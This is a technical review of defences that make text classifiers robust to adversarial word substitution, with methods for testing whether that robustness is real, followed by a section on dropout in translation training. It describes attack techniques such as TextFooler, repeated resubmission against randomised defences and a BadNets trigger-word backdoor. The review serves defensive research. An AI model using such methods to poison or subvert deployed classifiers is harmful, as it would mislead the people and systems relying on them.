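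Dynamic attention also worked against BadNets, an attack on the training data. The attacker adds texts that contain a trigger word and carry a chosen label, so that the trained classifier gives that label whenever the trigger appears. Dynamic attention cut the attack's success rate from 100% to less than 10%, while dropout barely reduced it. This fits the idea that the method removes tokens with an unusually strong influence. Dynamic attention was only partly effective against POR, which ties triggers to chosen hidden representations before fine-tuning.

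### Attacks designed against dynamic attention

An attacker who knows about dynamic attention could look for texts in which the changed words escape the selection. Shen and colleagues tested two such attacks, which accept a text only if its attention pattern meets a condition. When TextFooler attacked a static copy of fine-tuned BERT, the share of texts fooling the copy that also fooled dynamic attention rose from 34% to 37% under one condition and 55% under the other. But far fewer texts met the conditions, so the attacker's overall success fell from about 16% of reviews to 11% and 4%.

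The paper reports that the two attacks did not transfer better to the prefix-tuned and prompt-tuned models, but its table shows that the second one did under every attack method. Overall attack success still fell in each case. Both conditions were strict filters added to an existing search, so these results provide little evidence about an attack built around the defence from the start.

### Masking the words with the largest gradients

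Attention shows where a model gathers information, but a token can receive much attention without affecting the label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the token's embedding measures the token's influence more directly. The length of this gradient, called the token's saliency, is the fastest rate at which a small change in the embedding can raise the loss.

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* combines saliency with random noise in a method called RSMI. Training goes through these steps for each batch of texts:

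1. Add Gaussian noise to the outputs of three or four layers.
2. Compute the saliency of every token, using the correct label.
3. Replace the most salient tokens in each text, between two and four of them, with mask symbols.
4. Shift the embeddings along their gradients, as in adversarial training, and update the weights.

When the classifier is in use, the correct label is unknown, so RSMI computes saliency for the predicted label instead. It then makes its decision in two stages:

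1. Mask the most salient tokens and classify the masked text five times, with new noise each time.
2. If the vote is clear enough, return the winning label. With the published settings, this appears to require all five runs to agree: the test compares the vote with coin tosses, and a split of four to one gives 0.969, just short of the threshold of 0.98.
3. Otherwise, make 50 copies of the text, mask a random selection of the most salient tokens in each, and combine the predictions.

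The second stage targets attacked texts, which are assumed to produce split votes more often than clean ones. The table shows accuracy under the TextFooler attack for 1,000 texts per collection. In QNLI, the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. The middle column shows results for models trained with the full method but run without masking.

| Model and texts | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | RSMI without masking in use (%) | Full RSMI (%) |
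|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 5.9 | 34.9 | 56.4 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.5 | 47.0 | 73.4 |
| BERT, AG News | 16.8 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 23.9 | 66.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 19.8 | 34.1 | 49.0 |

These gains are large, especially since the attacker faced no extra limits in these tests. Noise and training account for more than half of the gain in four of the five rows. Masking then adds more than 20 points on film reviews but only 3 to 8 on news items.

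Even this added gain may come less from picking the right words than from varying the masks. In another test, RSMI without the second stage reached 64% against TextFooler, compared with 74.1% for the full method. The 74.1% matches the result for RoBERTa on AG News, where the model reached 66.4% without masking. Always masking the same most salient words therefore seems to have given no benefit there, and the gain seems to have come from the random selections in the second stage.

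For these results, the second stage averaged the scores of the 50 copies, so the attacker still received informative scores. Counting votes instead raised RoBERTa's accuracy under attack from 73.4% to 81.9% on IMDB and from 74.1% to 86.1% on AG News. As with MaskPure, some of this extra robustness comes from giving the attacker less information.

A theorem about the noise also guarantees that the label stays the same if the embeddings move by less than a certain distance. It does not certify any word substitution, because a near-synonym may lie farther away than that. The paper's formula for the distance is also doubtful. It divides by the amount of noise $\sigma$ in the first noisy layer, whereas in the standard result that the paper cites, the distance is proportional to $\sigma$. The two should agree when only one layer has noise, but at $\sigma = 0.4$ the paper's formula gives a distance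 6.25 times too large.

Computing gradients makes RSMI slow. On QNLI, it took 1.9 times as long to train as an ordinary classifier and 3.5 times as long to run. It also needs access to the model's weights, so a developer can't apply it to another company's classifier.

### Important words in honest texts

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the most attended tokens are also likely to be critical in normal texts. In an honest review, "love" may deserve all the attention it gets, and a defence that weakens it could turn a correct label into a wrong one. The cost to clean accuracy has been small so far:

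| Model and texts | No defence (%) | Dynamic attention (%) | With dropout added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned, Amazon | 93.0 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| BERT, prefix-tuned, Amazon | 94.8 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| BERT, prompt-tuned, Amazon | 90.6 | 90.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-2, Amazon | 93.6 | 93.2 | 90.9 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, Twitter | 93.6 | 92.1 | 91.7 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, Enron | 98.3 | 96.7 | 96.2 |

Dynamic attention alone never lowered accuracy by more than about 1.5 points, but on Enron that nearly doubled the share of misclassified emails, from 1.7% to 3.3%. Adding dropout brought the loss to 3 points for prompt-tuned BERT and 2.7 for GPT-2, so the combination is less attractive for those models.

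The losses are small partly because clean texts often make the same point more than once. The Amazon review says both "Great" and "love", and either word shows that the buyer is pleased. The masked tokens also keep their own vectors. For tasks such as translation, where every word matters, Shen and colleagues leave the most attended tokens unchanged and weaken those ranked just below them.

RSMI removes the chosen words from the input entirely, but it masks at most four, and its training prepares the model for missing words. In the five rows of the table above, turning on masking at inference changed clean accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.2 points. In a test with a fixed amount of noise, masking four words instead of two lowered the attack success rate from 24.2% to 21.0%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%.

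The objection is stronger when a developer masks salient words to detect attacks. GradMask, an earlier detector, masks the most salient tokens and flags a text if the classifier's confidence then changes sharply. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that masking more tokens made GradMask flag many clean texts, because the most salient tokens in a clean text carry its meaning. GradMask worked best against most attacks when it masked only one token. They also argue that saliency becomes unreliable after a successful attack, because the defender must compute it for the wrong label. RSMI has the same weakness.

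Their own detector, RTD-Guard, looks for words that fit their context badly. It uses ELECTRA, a model pretrained to spot words that another network has replaced, and masks the five most suspicious tokens. In a news item where an attacker had changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", masking restored the classifier's correct topic prediction, with a confidence of 0.96. At a false alarm rate of 10%, RTD-Guard caught 98.1% of the news items attacked with PWWS, compared with 90.9% for GradMask. It needed only two queries to the classifier. The attacks targeted an unguarded BERT, so the test does not cover an attacker who can also query the detector.

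Saliency can still save computation in detectors of this kind. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with a detector that masks each word in turn and has a language model fill the gap. Using gradients to skip unimportant words let the detector run with much less computation and no loss of accuracy.

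## Testing whether the robustness is real

A low attack success rate can mean that few altered texts fool the classifier. It can also mean that many do and the attacker's search failed to find them, in which case a better search will undo the defence. A developer can tell the two apart with six steps, each of which prevents a false conclusion:

1. Fix the denominator. Attack the same texts with and without the defence, and count successes among those that each classifier labelled correctly beforehand. Otherwise a change in counting can look like a change in robustness.
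2. Report clean accuracy beside every attack result. A sentiment classifier that answers "positive" to everything has an attack success rate of 0%, but it is useless.
3. Average over random draws, including separate training runs. Otherwise one lucky run can look like a better method.
4. Submit each finished text several more times. A single result can make the defence look too weak if the attacker was lucky, or too strong if the next try would have worked.
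5. Raise the number of random copies that the classifier combines. If attacks then succeed more often, noisy scores were misleading the search, and the apparent robustness was not real.
6. Test an attacker who knows the defence. Otherwise a method that stops only attackers who ignore it can pass for a general defence.

### Counts and averages

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) is a good example of the first two steps. It compares eight defences on six datasets and reports both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. On SST2, an undefended model scored 93.36% on clean text and 6.59% under TextFooler, which gives an attack success rate of (93.36 − 6.59)/93.36, or 92.94%, matching the paper's table. Wang and Lin left out generative models such as Llama 3 because these had classified unaltered texts poorly in early trials, so a low attack success rate would have been misleading.

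None of the eight defences is random at inference time. A randomised classifier labels some texts correctly only some of the time, so the denominator, the number of unaltered texts classified correctly, changes between runs. One solution is to classify every unaltered text 20 times and keep those labelled correctly in most runs. These runs also give the average clean accuracy.

Wang and Lin argue for attacking whole test sets instead of samples. If half of the attacks succeed, using all 1,821 texts in the SST2 test set instead of a sample of 1,000 lowers the standard error only from 1.6 to 1.2 percentage points. With a sample of 100, the standard error is 5 points, enough to hide many of the differences between defences.

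Results can vary much more between training runs. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, which introduced RSMI, reports three training runs for each of several methods on IMDB. With BERT and a method called InfoBERT, accuracy under attack ranged from 0.5% to 26.4%. RSMI with RoBERTa was steadier, at 69.5% to 73.4%. The paper's main results give the best run of each method, so the mean of 71.0% is a fairer figure for RSMI than the 73.4% in the previous section.

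### How randomness can hide a weakness

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences for image classifiers from one conference. Seven relied on depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Randomness was one of the ways in which the defences spoiled the gradient. If a network changes on every run, the gradient from a single run reflects that run's random draw as well as the network's lasting weaknesses. The remedy is to average over $k$ draws:

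$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(x; r_i)$$

Here $L(x; r_i)$ is the loss on image $x$ with random draw $r_i$. Averaging over $k$ draws shrinks the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so ten draws cut it to about a third. The part that all versions of the network share stays the same.

One of the broken defences resized each image at random and padded it with blank pixels. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they considered an attack over many more random patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs, so that a single lucky draw would not count.

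They also reported 0% accuracy for stochastic activation pruning, and although Dhillon and Carlini later had to correct that attack, the conclusion held.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is only confusing the attacker. One is that an attacker with less access does better than one with more. Shen and colleagues' tests of dropout showed a similar pattern, even though an attack that ignores the defence should not beat one that takes it into account. Texts built on a static copy of the classifier succeeded more often on a new submission than texts built by querying the randomised classifier.

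Another sign is that an attacker free to make unlimited changes still fails. The test for text is to let the attacker replace every word and check that its success rate approaches 100%. But a defence can show none of the signs and still be weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against the common practice of treating the five signs as a conclusive test.

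### Whether text is different

Shen and colleagues acknowledge the 2018 finding but reply that it mainly concerns images, whose pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text is discrete, so a gradient may point from the vector for "love" to a spot that matches no word. Even an attacker with an accurate gradient has to find a real word.

This makes gradient attacks harder, but most attacks on text classifiers compare scores instead, and an attacker can average scores too. In the earlier Amazon example, noise reversed the order of "love" and "Great" 12% of the time. If the attacker submits each shortened review ten times and averages the results, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores falls from 0.042 to 0.013, and the order reverses about once in 10,000 attempts.

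The averaging takes ten times as many queries. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust. I agree when the attacker can easily make more queries, but the extra queries matter if the service limits them or, as Shen and colleagues suggest, looks for long runs of similar texts. An attacker with a static copy of the model doesn't need the extra queries.

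Tests of a defence called *DiffuseDef* show that gradient attacks can also work on text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added a small denoising network between a text model's last hidden layer and its classification layer, and trained it to predict random noise in the hidden representation. To classify a text, the defence makes ten noisy copies of its hidden representation, removes the predicted noise in five steps, and classifies the average of the denoised copies.

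With BERT on AG News, DiffuseDef kept 84.5% accuracy under TextFooler but only 59.4% under T-PGD, which uses the model's gradients. On IMDB, accuracy was 82.1% under TextFooler but 28.2% under SemAttack, another gradient attack. The attacks also differ in how they change the text, so gradients may not explain the whole gap. Still, Shen and colleagues' reply gives little reason to skip gradient attacks when testing a text defence.

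### Ten submissions per text

If a classifier labels a text correctly with probability $p$ on each independent run, the probability that it is correct $N$ times in a row is $p^N$. At $p = 0.9$, the chance of ten correct answers is only 35%. An attacker only needs to see the label and resubmit the same input until the classifier gets it wrong. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*.

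Repeating an attack gains nothing against a static classifier. On average, a randomised classifier is no safer than its static version. Lucas and colleagues state that this holds for every input, but it fails for inputs that the static version always gets wrong. They confirmed the average result on CIFAR-10 images, using a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of each image. Fresh noise on every query made the classifier less robust to repeated attempts than reusing the same noise, even with 100 copies per vote.

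Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They submitted the texts that TextFooler had built on a static copy ten times each, and counted a success if at least one submission got the wrong label. The table shows successes as a percentage of the texts that had fooled the static copy. Dynamic attention is their method of masking the tokens that receive the most attention.

| Model and texts | Dropout, one submission | Dropout, ten | Dynamic attention, one submission | Dynamic attention, ten |
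|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned, Amazon | 46.6 | 93.2 | 33.5 | 47.5 |
| BERT, prefix-tuned, Amazon | 56.2 | 98.9 | 38.7 | 55.4 |
| BERT, prompt-tuned, Amazon | 47.7 | 79.8 | 43.2 | 56.4 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, Twitter | 69.6 | 99.0 | 62.7 | 81.5 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, Enron | 39.2 | 68.2 | 37.8 | 59.5 |

If every text had the same chance $q$ of fooling the classifier on each try, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed with probability $1-(1-q)^{10}$. For the first row, this gives 99.8% for dropout and 98.3% for dynamic attention, well above the 93.2% and 47.5% that Shen and colleagues measured.

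The gaps arise because some texts work much more reliably than others. If text $i$ has its own chance $q_i$, the expected success rate over $n$ texts is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-q_i)^{10}$$

For a given average chance, this is highest when all the $q_i$ are equal. It falls as the texts divide into some that nearly always work and others that never do. In the extreme case, where every $q_i$ is 0 or 1, ten tries succeed no more often than one try.

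The percentages in the first row correspond to 442 texts. Of these, 30 failed all ten times against dropout, and 232 failed all ten times against dynamic attention. If all texts were equally likely to fail against a given defense, we would expect about one to do so against dropout and seven or eight against dynamic attention.

Dividing the success rate for one submission by the rate for ten gives a rough chance of success per try for the texts that worked at least once. This chance is 50% for dropout and 70% for dynamic attention. With dropout, nearly every text works at least once in ten tries, but on average only about half the time. Dynamic attention seems to block about half of the texts reliably, while most of the others work on most tries.

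Dropout therefore offers very little protection on these reviews against an attacker who can try ten times. With texts built on a static copy, ten submissions raise the attacker's success from 22.1% to 44.3% of correctly classified reviews, close to the 47.5% for a classifier with no defence. Against dynamic attention, success rises only from 15.9% to 22.6%. Dropout protects better on Enron emails, where ten submissions succeed on 30.0% of correctly classified texts, compared with 44.0% without a defence.

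Resubmission also weakens the case for combining the two defences. Shen and colleagues recommend the combination for fine-tuned and prefix-tuned BERT. It did slightly better than dynamic attention alone on a single submission to the fine-tuned Amazon model, but with ten submissions it did worse than dynamic attention alone in all five settings.

The test should include unaltered texts as a control, since some of them will also get a wrong label at least once in ten runs. A developer can stop an attacker from resubmitting the same text until the label changes by deriving the random seed from the text, so that the same text always gets the same label. But the attacker could still get a new seed by changing a comma.

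### Robustness to random noise

Shen and colleagues also measured how dropout affects robustness to random changes. They took 200 Amazon texts, made 500 copies of each, and added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a random 10% of the tokens. A text counted as robust only if the classifier labelled all 500 copies correctly. Averaged over 14 noise strengths, dynamic attention kept 98% of the static model's robustness and dropout kept 83%. Combining the two also kept 83%.

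A text passes this test only if all 500 answers are correct, so even rare errors can make it fail. If dropout causes an error on a text in one run out of 1,000, the text has a 39% chance of failing, since $1 - 0.999^{500}$ is about 0.39. The result supports the finding that dropout is less stable, but a loss of 17% does not mean that dropout mislabels 17% more texts in normal use. The noise was also random rather than chosen by an attacker.

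### Adding more copies

In an experiment without RSMI's noise layers, its developers found that combining predictions from more randomly masked copies of a text made a classifier easier to attack. If combining random copies makes a classifier more robust, using more of them should help, or at least do no harm. The developers trained a model on texts with a few words masked at random, then attacked it while it combined predictions from 1, 5, 10 or 50 masked copies. The last column shows a model that always masks the most salient words, with no randomness. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

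| Words masked | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies | Most salient words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7 | 98.0 | 99.7 | 100 | 96.6 |
| 2 | 76.6 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 96.3 | 83.1 |
| 3 | 70.1 | 86.3 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| 4 | 65.3 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| 5 | 68.4 | 86.3 | 90.7 | 96.3 | 80.7 |

The attack's success rate rose with the number of copies in every row. The researchers concluded that the robustness of random masking came largely from disrupting the attack, an effect that fades as more copies steady the scores.

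An attacker can get scores from the one-copy classifier that are as steady as the 50-copy classifier's by submitting each text 50 times and averaging the results. The 50-copy column therefore better shows what a patient attacker could achieve, although a text that fools the average will not fool every copy. Masking the most salient words did better than 50 random copies in all five rows. Since that model has no randomness, its small advantage can't come from noisy scores.

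DiffuseDef does better on this test. On AG News, using a single noisy copy instead of averaging ten lowered its accuracy under TextFooler from 84.5% to 64.2%, and removing the denoising lowered it to 57.1%. Averaging over copies therefore seems to make the representation itself more robust. But Li and colleagues attribute part of the increase in queries to randomness, which makes vulnerable words harder to find. They also found fewer texts in which one word had a very high importance score, so the attack may still be missing adversarial texts that would fool the model.

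A related check is to attack the defence with its random seed fixed. Lucas and colleagues did this with DiffPure, which adds noise to images and then removes it. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with the same noise on every query, 83% with two alternating noise patterns, and 88% with fresh noise each time. Most of the robustness therefore came from the denoising, but 21 points depended on the noise changing between queries. For test-time dropout, fixing the seed leaves a single thinned network, so any advantage over the ordinary static model would have to come from that network's weights.

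### Testing an informed attacker

Extreme confidence can mislead a search as much as noise can. Suppose a two-label classifier converts a raw score $s$ into a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If deleting "love" lowers $s$ from 40 to 30, the confidence rounds to 1 both times, and the word seems unimportant. Dividing the raw scores by 10 gives confidences of 0.982 and 0.953, which makes the word's effect visible. The label depends only on whether $s$ is positive, so this rescaling doesn't change which texts fool the classifier.

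*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that very overconfident and very underconfident text classifiers both seem more robust than they are. Simply rescaling the scores removed much of the apparent gain, and choosing the scaling to suit the attack removed nearly all of it. A tester should therefore give the attacker raw or rescaled scores. RSMI's developers averaged raw scores in their main tests for a similar reason.

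This matters for Wang and Lin's own method, TTSO++, which rescales the scores during training and performed best in their benchmark. With BERT on SST2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 43.3% with no loss of clean accuracy. They attribute the gain to better-calibrated confidence, but they report no attacks on the model after rescaling its scores. Part of the gain could therefore be the illusion of robustness that they describe.

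A strong test of dropout would let the attacker search on a static copy of the model with raw scores, or average each score over at least ten random runs. The search should continue past the first error until the average confidence in the wrong label is high. The tester would then submit each finished text ten times and report the average success rate and the share of texts that succeeded at least once.

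Athalye and colleagues also advise running several attacks and taking the worst result for each input. TextFooler succeeded on 47.5% of Amazon reviews against the static fine-tuned model, and PWWS succeeded on 61.3%. An attacker who can use both would succeed on at least 61.3%, and probably more.

Shen and colleagues aimed their two adaptive attacks at dynamic attention and did not run this kind of search against dropout. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* identifies the same gap in the testing of DiffuseDef and MaskPure. Researchers have broken DiffPure, an image defence, by computing gradients through its whole denoising process. The text defences may prove stronger, but their good results so far are against attacks that were not designed to defeat them.

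### What a certificate adds

A certificate does not depend on a search for attacks, so a weak search cannot affect it. With $\beta$ set to 1, RanMASK's guarantee covers every attacker who changes no more than the stated number of words, including one who knows the weights and can see the raw scores.

The guarantee is narrow, however. Even at a masking rate of 90%, the corrected median certificate on AG News covered only about four changed words, while Hoang and colleagues let their attacker change 15 words in a text of 50. For changes of that size, a developer still has to rely on attack tests. A certificate also gives the minimum robustness of a defence rather than its typical performance.

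Even a certified classifier can make mistakes when it estimates the vote from a small sample, because the guarantee applies to the vote over all possible copies. Suppose the correct label still has 60% of that vote after an attack and one other label has the rest. A random sample of 101 copies then gives the wrong majority about 2% of the time, and ten submissions give at least one wrong label about 19% of the time. With 1,001 copies, the chance of an error on one submission is less than one in a billion.

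Fixing the set of masks would also stop an attacker from gaining by repetition. However, the statistical bound assumes that the masks are drawn independently of the text, and an attacker who knew the fixed masks could choose words to exploit them. Drawing a large sample of new masks keeps the guarantee valid but requires more computation for every text.

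## Choosing dropout when training translation and summarisation models

Training-time dropout does little to protect text classifiers from attack, but it often improves translations and summaries. Models trained on little text usually benefit most because they overfit most. What the developer drops also matters, because removing words can badly harm a model trained on only a few thousand sentences.

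A translation model usually has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into hidden representations, and a decoder, which generates the translation one token at a time from those representations and the tokens already generated. During training, the decoder receives the earlier words of a human translation instead of its own output. Word dropout can therefore remove words from the source sentence, the decoder's input, or both.

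The main experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and nearly all of them trained small models from scratch. Today's systems translate far better, so the differences between methods matter more than the absolute scores. All BLEU and ROUGE scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

### How the amount of data matters

In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) trained a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, to translate German talks into English. They raised the dropout rate on embeddings and hidden units from 0.2 to 0.5, raised word dropout from 0.1 to 0.3 for source words, and added it at 0.3 for target words. With 100,000 English words of training text (about 5,000 sentence pairs), BLEU rose from 12.4 to 15.9. With 3.2 million words, it rose from 32.0 to 33.6.

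These results are averages of three training runs that differed little, so chance probably doesn't explain them. But the experiment compares heavy dropout with light dropout, not with no dropout, and it can't separate the effect of dropping words from that of dropping units. The small model also remained poor even after further tuning, for example translating the German for "conquered" as "doing".

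Araabi and Monz (2020), in *Optimizing Transformer for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, changed one setting at a time in a transformer trained on the same kind of talks. The table shows how much each change added to BLEU for different numbers of sentence pairs. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 165,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
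| Ordinary dropout from 0.1 to 0.3 | +1.4 | +4.3 | +2.9 | +3.1 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Decoder layers dropped at 0.3 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Target words dropped at 0.1 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Units inside the feed-forward network dropped at 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Ordinary dropout helped at every size, and the other three kinds mostly helped the smaller models. Araabi and Monz had chosen these rates for the smallest collection, which put the larger ones at a disadvantage. When they tuned each size separately, 0.3 remained the best rate for ordinary dropout, while the best rate for decoder layers fell from 0.3 to 0.1 as the data grew.

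The best word dropout rate for source words instead rose with the amount of data, from 0 with up to 10,000 pairs to 0.1 with 20,000 or 40,000 and 0.2 with more. The usual advice to use more dropout on less data therefore does not apply to source words.

### Units, layers or words

Wu and colleagues provide the fairest comparison of what to drop. They tested their combined method, UniDrop, on translation between English and four other languages in both directions. The gains below are averages over these eight tasks, measured against a baseline that already uses ordinary dropout at 0.3.

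| What is dropped | BLEU gained when added alone | BLEU lost when removed from the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Units, in four further places | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Decoder layers | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Source and target words | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| All three | 1.52 | – |

Unit dropout performed best partly because it is applied in four places in the network. The separate gains from the three kinds of dropout add up to 1.77, not much more than the 1.52 from combining them, so their effects overlap only a little. This fits Wu and colleagues' analysis, in which each kind penalises a different part of the loss's curvature.

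Dropout rates needed to be lower when unit, layer and word dropout were combined than when each was used alone. On German to English, the best rates for each type alone were 0.2 for units, 0.2 for layers and 0.3 for words. When Wu and colleagues combined them, they used 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and BLEU rose and then fell as they increased any one of these rates. They dropped words from only half of the sentences. Dropping words from every sentence instead lowered BLEU by 0.2 to 0.4 on the three tasks they tested.

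### Why Token Drop helped in one study and hurt in another

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Token Drop mechanism for Neural Machine Translation*, got much more out of dropping words. Their method replaces source tokens with an "unknown" symbol with probability 0.15, and tokens in the decoder's input with probability 0.2 or 0.3. It also gives the encoder two extra tasks during training:

1. Decide from each token's hidden representation whether the token is original or replaced.
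2. Predict the original token behind each symbol from the surrounding words, much as BERT does in pretraining.

The losses on both tasks count as much as the translation loss. The table shows BLEU scores after training on 1.25 million sentence pairs for Chinese and 610,000 for Romanian. The last row also uses the word replacement from the row above.

| Training method | Chinese to English | English to Romanian | Romanian to English |
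|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout at 0.3 | 45.5 | 34.6 | 34.0 |
| Some word vectors set to zero | 46.1 | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| Some words replaced with the symbol | 47.2 | 35.3 | 35.1 |
| Both extra tasks added | 47.8 | 35.7 | 35.7 |

Replacing words accounts for about two thirds of the total gain in each column, and the extra tasks for the rest.

In *Joint Dropout*, Araabi, Niculae and Monz (2023) then tested Token Drop on much smaller collections of German and English talks. They compared it with their own method, Joint Dropout, on a default transformer and on the one Araabi and Monz had tuned for small datasets.

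| Model | 5,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs | 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned transformer | 13.4 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| Tuned, with Token Drop | 9.5 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Tuned, with Joint Dropout | 15.2 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| Default transformer | 8.6 | 12.1 | 16.6 |
| Default, with Token Drop | 5.3 | 8.9 | 14.6 |
| Default, with Joint Dropout | 9.8 | 14.5 | 19.1 |

When data was scarce, Token Drop clearly lowered scores in five of the six comparisons and raised the score by 0.9 in the sixth. The paper calls it ineffective in this setting, which understates both the harm and the gain.

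The most likely reason for the conflict is the amount of data. On the tuned transformer, the effect of Token Drop rose from −3.9 to −1.2 to +0.9 as the data grew, and Zhang and colleagues' Chinese collection was over 60 times larger than the largest one here. Araabi and Monz found that dropping no source words worked best on the two smallest collections, which fits this explanation.

An example from the Joint Dropout paper suggests how the harm arises. Token Drop may blank out "Rom" in the German sentence "Sie hat Rom besucht" ("She visited Rome") and still train the model to write "Rome". A model trained on a million sentence pairs can learn which words tend to fit such a gap, but one trained on 5,000 can do little except memorise the answer or learn to write words that the source does not support.

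Joint Dropout avoids this by replacing matching phrases in both sentences with paired placeholders. The model learns to translate "X1 hat X2 besucht" as "Y1 visited Y2", and never has to translate a phrase that is missing from its input. With 10,000 sentence pairs, this raised the tuned model's BLEU from 18.0 to 19.9. Using placeholders only in the source lowered BLEU to 17.3, and using them only in the translation lowered it to 15.5.

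The studies also differ in how many source sentences they leave intact. At a rate of 0.15, Token Drop leaves only about 4% of 20-word sentences intact ($0.85^{20} \approx 0.04$). Wu and colleagues left at least half intact, and Joint Dropout adds the altered sentences to the originals instead of replacing them. A version of Token Drop that kept more sentences intact might do less harm on small collections.

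Two other explanations are weaker. The first is that adding Token Drop may have been too much for the tuned transformer, which already used several kinds of dropout, including some on target words. But Token Drop also harmed the default transformer, which had only ordinary dropout at 0.1. The second is that Araabi and colleagues probably left out the extra tasks, since they describe Token Drop simply as replacing tokens with a tag. But replacing tokens without those tasks was enough to improve Chinese translation.

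Sennrich and Zhang's result is harder to reconcile with the other findings, because they improved a model trained on 5,000 sentence pairs while dropping 30% of the words. Their gain may have come mostly from the heavier unit dropout. How the words are dropped may also matter. In the Joint Dropout experiments, setting word vectors to zero slightly improved both transformers trained on 5,000 pairs, while Token Drop lowered their scores by more than three points.

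### Making two random passes agree

With ordinary dropout, only random versions of the network run during training, but the finished system uses the full one. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, reduced this mismatch by training the random versions to agree with each other. Each training example passes through the network twice, with different units dropped. This gives two probability distributions, $P_1$ and $P_2$, over the possible next tokens. The loss for the correct token $y$ is

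$$-\ln P_1(y) - \ln P_2(y) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[ D(P_1 \,\|\, P_2) + D(P_2 \,\|\, P_1) \Big]$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalises disagreement.

Suppose only two words are possible, and the passes give the correct one probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The first two terms add up to 0.73. The two divergences are 0.092 and 0.105, so with $\alpha = 5$ the penalty is 0.49 and the total is 1.22. If both passes gave the correct word a probability of 0.7, the penalty would be zero and the total would be 0.71. Without the penalty, the totals would be 0.73 and 0.71, so ordinary training would only slightly favour the second case.

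R-Drop improved translation at every dataset size Liang and colleagues tried. BLEU rose by an average of 2.2 points over eight tasks with about 170,000 sentence pairs, by 1.8 with 4.5 million English-German pairs, and by 1.3 with 36 million English-French pairs. The gains shrink with more data, as one would expect if they come from less overfitting, although the languages and model sizes also differ.

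The method roughly doubles the computation per training step and needs more steps to reach its best result. Liang and colleagues tried to save time by applying it only every second, fifth or tenth step, but the model overfitted and BLEU fell. Adding a third pass raised BLEU by only 0.05 points on German-to-English translation. On that task, a dropout rate of 0.3 in both passes gave the best score, 37.3. A rate of 0.5 still gave 36.5, compared with 34.6 for ordinary training.

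For summarisation, R-Drop was used to fine-tune BART, a pretrained model that reads a text and writes a new one, on 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.16 to 44.51; ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, rose from 21.28 to 21.58; and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest shared sequence, rose from 40.90 to 41.24. The scores without R-Drop appear to come from BART's original paper, so small differences in training could account for part of these gains. Pretraining may also have left less overfitting for R-Drop to correct.

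### Higher ROUGE, less new phrasing

A higher ROUGE score does not always mean a better summary, because a model can raise it by copying more of the article. Boutkan, Rau and colleagues (2019), in *Point-less*, ran into this with a pointer-generator network. For each word of the summary, this network mixes two options: generating a word from its vocabulary or copying one from the article. If $g$ is the weight on generating, the probability of a word $w$ is

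$$P(w) = g \, P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1-g) \, P_{\text{copy}}(w)$$

The network relied too much on copying, so the researchers set $g$ to 1 for a random 20% of the training summaries, hoping the network would learn to generate more of its own phrasing. They call this dropout, although it switches off the copying mechanism for a whole summary rather than dropping individual units.

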